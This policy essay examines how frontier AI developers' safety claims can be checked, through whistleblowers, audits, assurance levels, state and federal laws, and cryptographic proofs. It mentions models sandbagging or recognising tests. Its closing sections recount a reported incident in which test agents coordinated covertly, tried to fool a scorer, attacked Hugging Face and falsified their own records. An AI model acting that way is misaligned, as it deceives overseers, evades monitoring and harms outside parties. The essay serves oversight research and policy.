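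Insiders have the best record of exposing false declarations. They brought both the Illumina case and the case against MORSECORP, the defence contractor that overstated its security score. Nothing in either settlement suggests that the government would have noticed by itself. But the False Claims Act let those insiders sue and rewarded them well. An employee who reports Calder under SB 53 gets some protection against retaliation but no money, and may lose a well-paid job and shares in the company. Some people would report anyway, out of conscience, but few employees may know how the tests went, so the company could easily guess who had talked.

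Even a state attorney general with subpoena power can struggle to get evidence. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, a false declaration is much less likely to be proved false than to be detected, even after a widely reported attack.

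### Honest mistakes

The calculation assumes that the company knows its claim is false. A company that believes its claim does not expect a fine, so a larger $F$ does not change what it says. Suppose 2 of 100 safety statements are lies and 8 are honest mistakes. A penalty that deterred every liar would still leave 8 false statements, and readers could not tell which.

The laws deliberately exempt most honest mistakes. The False Claims Act requires at least recklessness, and SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. This is fair to developers, since nobody knows how to test a frontier model perfectly. A company that risked ruin for every honest error would also probably publish as little as it could.

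Penalties can reduce some errors indirectly. A signer who could be liable for recklessness has a reason to ask more questions, and a lab that wants to call its testing reasonable has a reason to keep up with what other labs do. But questions can't uncover what nobody in the company knows, for example that a model performed below its true ability in tests.

Penalties that depend on what a company knew can also discourage it from testing thoroughly. If Calder's testers spend another month on elicitation and find that the model solves 30 hacking tasks instead of 15, the company can no longer claim in good faith that the risk is below its threshold. Even a memo that raises the possibility could become evidence against it. A lawyer might therefore advise the testers to stop after the first result, or to discuss their doubts by phone instead of in writing. The rule against deliberate ignorance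 is supposed to prevent this, but a court would have to distinguish a team that avoided the truth from one that ran out of time before a release.

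## What independent verification would add and what it would cost

A larger fine doesn't help Calder's testers find a mistake they haven't noticed, but other people looking at the same records might find it. How much those people find depends on what they can see and which question they have to answer.

### Six ways to check a claim

Suppose Calder 3 scored below the threshold in April only because its command line kept crashing in eight of the 40 hacking tasks, and nobody at Calder has noticed.

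The cheapest addition to Calder's signature would be a requirement that it keep its transcripts, test settings and dated threshold in case someone wants to inspect them. Normally nobody would, but if Calder 3 later helped someone break into a hospital's network, an investigator could read the April transcripts and find the crashes. Calder could also send a regulator a hash of the whole archive on the day it signs. The investigator could then use the hash to check whether the archive had been edited since, and the hash itself would reveal nothing about the contents.

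A regulator could check a random sample, as CISA would have done under the cancelled federal plan for software. CISA would have had thousands of suppliers to choose from, but there are so few frontier developers that sampling within one company's tests makes more sense. If Calder recorded 400 attempts and falsified 20, a checker who read 50 transcripts chosen at random would have about a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 20. The checker would almost certainly see the crashes too, since they affected a fifth of the tasks. But if Calder left some attempts out of the archive, the sample could not include them.

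Internal auditors are employees who check other departments and report to the board. They can see nearly everything without any new outsider learning the company's secrets, and they might well find the crashes. But their work is not independent verification, because the board also benefits from an early release. The public may also never learn the result.

An outside compliance auditor would check whether Calder did what it promised in its own framework. The auditor could compare the hashes of the tested and released models, confirm that Calder set the threshold before the test, and check whether the safety filters are on. But if Calder promised only one attempt per task, it would pass the audit by making just one.

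In an assessment of adequacy, an outside assessor judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough, and so could object that one attempt is too few. This judgment is more useful but harder to make, because there is no agreement on how many attempts are enough.

With continuous access, outsiders can look at the company's systems at any time, sometimes from a desk in its offices. If Calder switched off a filter in July, the outsiders could notice within days.

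The entries in this table are rough judgements.

| Check | Crashing command line | Different model released | Framework that asks too little | Filter switched off in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept | Only if someone investigates | Only if someone investigates | No | Only if someone investigates |
| Random sample of tests | Very likely | Only if it covers release records | No | No |
| Internal audit | Likely | Likely | Perhaps | Likely |
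| Outside audit of compliance | Perhaps | Likely | No | At the next audit |
| Outside assessment of adequacy | Likely | Likely | Likely, with a good assessor | At the next assessment |
| Continuous access | Likely | Within days | Only if assessors may judge it | Within days |

None of these checks reliably shows whether a model behaved the same way in the tests as it does in use. Outsiders can bring tests the model has never seen, but it may recognise those as tests too.

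### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal led by Miles Brundage, grades audits by how much the reader still has to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Several versions of a model and some non-public information, for a few weeks | Mostly how one system behaves, relying heavily on what the company provides | The best of current practice |
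| AAL-2 | Samples of logs, computing records, unredacted safety cases and staff interviews, for months | How well the company as a whole manages risk, with less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access across the company's systems and processes | As for AAL-2, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | That no deception large enough to matter has taken place | Not yet feasible |

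AAL-4 is hard because an auditor would need to know that there are no hidden logs or undisclosed models. Computing records can help. If Calder's chips were busy for 90 days and its logs account for only 60, Calder has to explain the other 30. But an auditor can only ask for records from data centres it knows about.

The levels would help readers most by showing how little some audits establish. If Calder advertised only that it had "passed an independent audit", a customer could not tell whether two people had spent a week with the model or twenty had spent six months at its offices. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that a finding lapse automatically when its assumptions no longer hold. An audit of Calder 3 might lapse when Calder gives the model new tools, whereas a signed Common Form covered later versions by default.

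Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and might gain work from such a scheme. They also have more experience of such assessments than almost anyone else.

### New laws in Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under SB 315, which the General Assembly passed this year, a large developer must hire a third party for an annual audit from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result.

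The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law containing the framework and transparency duties. That section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor should have to consider whether the developer's safety claims were honest. But the law does not tell the auditor to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

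Illinois auditors can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer can make them read the materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The law doesn't mention interviews. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because having a million documents can be as useless as having none.

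The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law entitles state officials only to the redacted version, so they may struggle to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides an embarrassing finding. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A thorough audit could cost more than the first penalty, so a company might save money by skipping it, at least the first time.

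Most leading US developers would find it hard to avoid the law by leaving Illinois. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the US AI market.

California has instead started with the auditors, through two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that became law on 9 September 2026. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organizations. These organizations can charge the companies they assess "reasonable market rates". The law explicitly does not require any developer to hire one. A developer might still choose to, because an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm from its model.

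AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before offering or conducting audits of compliance with California's AI laws. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) also shows that an earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. According to the final summary, the bill bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. An auditor hoping for a job at Calder could therefore write a favourable report and apply as soon as the audit ended.

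Virginia may follow as the third state. It has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing law for such bodies, and legislators there will probably consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

### The two tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The federal bill would require both kinds of outside check. The version the U.S. House of Representatives published in July would require large developers to have an annual audit of compliance with their own frameworks. Its wording is close to Illinois's law, but it adds a right of access to staff and systems. The audit would cover only compliance with the framework, so the auditor would not have to consider whether the transparency report was misleading.

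The stricter tier covers "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the previous three years. They would need the compliance audit and also a licensed IVO, which would judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. The IVO would work as follows:

1. It would assess the developer continuously, including its internal use of models, and report at least every six months.
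2. It would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the government's copy. Any material limit on its access would have to be in the report.
3. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether that was enough.
4. If the IVO learned that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.
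5. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could order the company to suspend or restrict the model.

The government could also revoke the IVO's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give an IVO a strong reason to report bad news. But the bill would weaken that incentive by protecting IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe them nothing. Without some protection, however, insurers might refuse to cover IVOs.

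If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, some very large developers might not have an IVO until the second half of 2028 or later. The licensing rules would be due by the end of June 2027, and these developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire an IVO.

### Proving that a test took place

Cryptography can help a little with developers' worry that auditors will see too much and with auditors' worry that they won't see enough.

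Outsiders need to know which file produced a test result, and a hash alone can't show that. One way to show it is to run the test in a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to look inside. Calder would load the encrypted weights of Calder 3, and the auditor would load secret test questions. The enclave would run the test, and its chip would sign a statement giving the score and the hashes of the model and the test. The enclave would hide the weights from the auditor and the questions from Calder, so Calder could not train future models on the questions.

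This depends on the chip. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted the keys used to sign such statements with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needed physical access to the machine, but in a safety test the company with a reason to cheat may well own it. Running the test in a neutral data centre would reduce the risk, but Calder would have to send its weights there.

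Another method is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Nobody has to trust the hardware, but the proofs are slow to produce. zkLLM, a 2024 system, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. If Calder makes 400 attempts and the model runs 200 times in each, proving all 80,000 runs one after another at 15 minutes each would take more than two years. Newer methods are probably faster, and Calder could use many machines or prove only a random sample.

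Even a perfect proof could show only that a particular model scored 15 on a particular test. A reader would also need to know that the test was hard enough, that the model performed as well as it could, and that Calder had not run the test five times and submitted the lowest score. Calder could rule out such selective reporting by registering every run in advance, but only if someone could confirm that there were no unregistered runs.

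### The case against compulsory audits

The most immediate objection to independent verification is that too few people can do it. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet SB 315's requirements at first, because financial auditors may know little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, so auditors would have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

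Auditing every federal software supplier would have been infeasible, but the Future of Life Institute's index of leading AI developers covers only nine companies. Even if each audit needed 30 specialists, auditing all nine would take 270 people. That many may be hard to find by 2028, but the number is not unreasonable, and the FRONTIER Act would let IVOs hire subcontractors for particular skills.

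Paying them would be affordable too. If each specialist cost $1 million a year, including computing, a team of 30 would cost $30 million. That is less than 1% of what a "very large" developer spends on AI, which averages at least $3.3 billion a year. These staffing figures are guesses. The burden would be heavier on a company just above the lower threshold, but a compliance audit should also need fewer people.

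The tests themselves are a harder problem. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Krywko also found that no standard exists for a rigorous audit, although the Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted" standards. Critics can reasonably say that governments are about to require professional opinions that auditors don't yet know how to form.

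This objection is much stronger against judging adequacy than against checking compliance. An auditor does not need a mature science to find out whether a filter is on or whether a company ran the tests it reported. It would make sense to start with those questions, as Illinois has, though there is a risk that auditors will never move on to judging adequacy.

Audits could also leak secrets. The evaluator METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers broke into a researcher's poorly secured application and stole a key to public AI models. They used about $600,000 of credits over three weeks before METR noticed, partly because heavy usage and odd error messages were routine. In May, hackers who may have wanted access to frontier models began a sustained campaign against METR. Around the same time, a bug exposed a database that accidentally included some sensitive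 data from AI companies' models. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had seen any private data.

METR itself calls these incidents near-misses. Any organisation that works with several leading developers is an attractive target because one break-in could yield secrets from all of them. Having auditors work on the developer's premises, as both Illinois and the federal bill allow, would reduce this risk, but it would also slow their work and give the developer more control over it.

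Delay matters most if a company can't release a model until an auditor approves it. Waiting 30 days would cost Calder the same $90 million it hoped to gain by cutting its tests short. Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act requires approval before every release, so their audits should cause little delay. But the results can come late. If Calder releases a model every four months and has an audit each December, the January model may have been in use for 11 months by the time of the audit.

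The most serious objection is that customers and legislators might worry less about a company that has passed an audit, even if the audit was as unreliable as Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits. SB 813 addresses a small part of this problem by requiring the state to announce that publishing its criteria does not mean it endorses any model. A report that states its assurance level and lists what the auditor could not see would be more useful, and the FRONTIER Act requires this of IVOs.

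The false comfort would be worse if auditors depended on the companies they audited. Concern for its reputation did not stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books, though the Transparency Coalition cites the firm's later collapse as evidence that reputation keeps auditors honest. In all three schemes a developer can choose and pay its own auditor, though IVOs would need a federal licence. The schemes forbid tying an auditor's pay to its findings, but an auditor would still have an incentive to please the developer in order to be hired again the next year.

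A regulator could instead assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund, two of the changes tested together in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests exploring other ways to pay auditors and recommends cooling-off periods before they change jobs. It also calls for a body to audit the auditors, like the one that oversees the firms auditing US public companies.

Evaluators can lose their independence through friendship with a company's staff as well as through money. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed putting outside evaluators inside frontier companies with access like that of internal risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that this was likely to lead to "cultural capture". Under Amodei's plan, evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could not redact a finding merely because it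 was unfavourable. Anthropic could still redact proprietary information, and the evaluators might disagree with the company about what counts as proprietary.

### METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

The inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is an example of independent review in practice. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that on 26 August OpenAI published its own 37-page account, alongside a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research.

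*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other discovered they could leave messages in an internal software store, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

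Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags. But they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 11 July they started attacking Hugging Face, and about 700 agents took part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, although early accounts suggested that it was to steal the answers. They also learned to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications.

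METR took no fee but used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with Europe's appointment of 60 independent experts in June. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could redact any non-public information except the scope and terms of the inquiry. It also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone.

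A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact what it disliked and refuse to invite the investigators back. The investigators concede some of this, writing that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected judgement calls during editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

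"In any sense" is too strong. OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that it said were unredacted. It had planned a two-day visit to its premises, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for six days in total. They published findings that were unflattering to OpenAI, and reported that it had made no important redactions beyond those they noted.

The free credits matter mainly because of what METR could do with them. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents missed data and sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that the agents had lied. With public funding and permission to use another company's model, they could at least have compared the results.

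The larger limitation was that the investigators did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation, whether its fixes would work, or whether the claims in its report were accurate. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but much weaker evidence of whether OpenAI's statements on safety were true. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have a right to the records it reasonably needed, and the government could read its unredacted report. The IVO would also have to disclose its funding and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It is unclear whether METR could show this while accepting free credits.

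### Who wants audits

OpenAI asked Congress in September for national safety rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the request included independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release, which is more than the FRONTIER Act requires. On 15 September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported "parts of" the bill. This was the first time OpenAI had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

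OpenAI may sincerely want audits, especially after the Hugging Face attack. It also has commercial reasons to prefer this federal bill, which would impose similar costs on its competitors and could block stricter state rules. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as supporters of SB 315, while trade groups raised concerns about liability, standards and open-source developers.

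Some advocates also have an interest in the outcome. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), a January analysis of an earlier version of the bill, names Fathom, which Andrew Freedman runs, as the bill's sponsor. State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

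The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log cases of agents misbehaving and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them. This is narrower than a general audit, and companies could start now, without a new law or an agreed audit standard. However, outside researchers could take part only if companies invited them.
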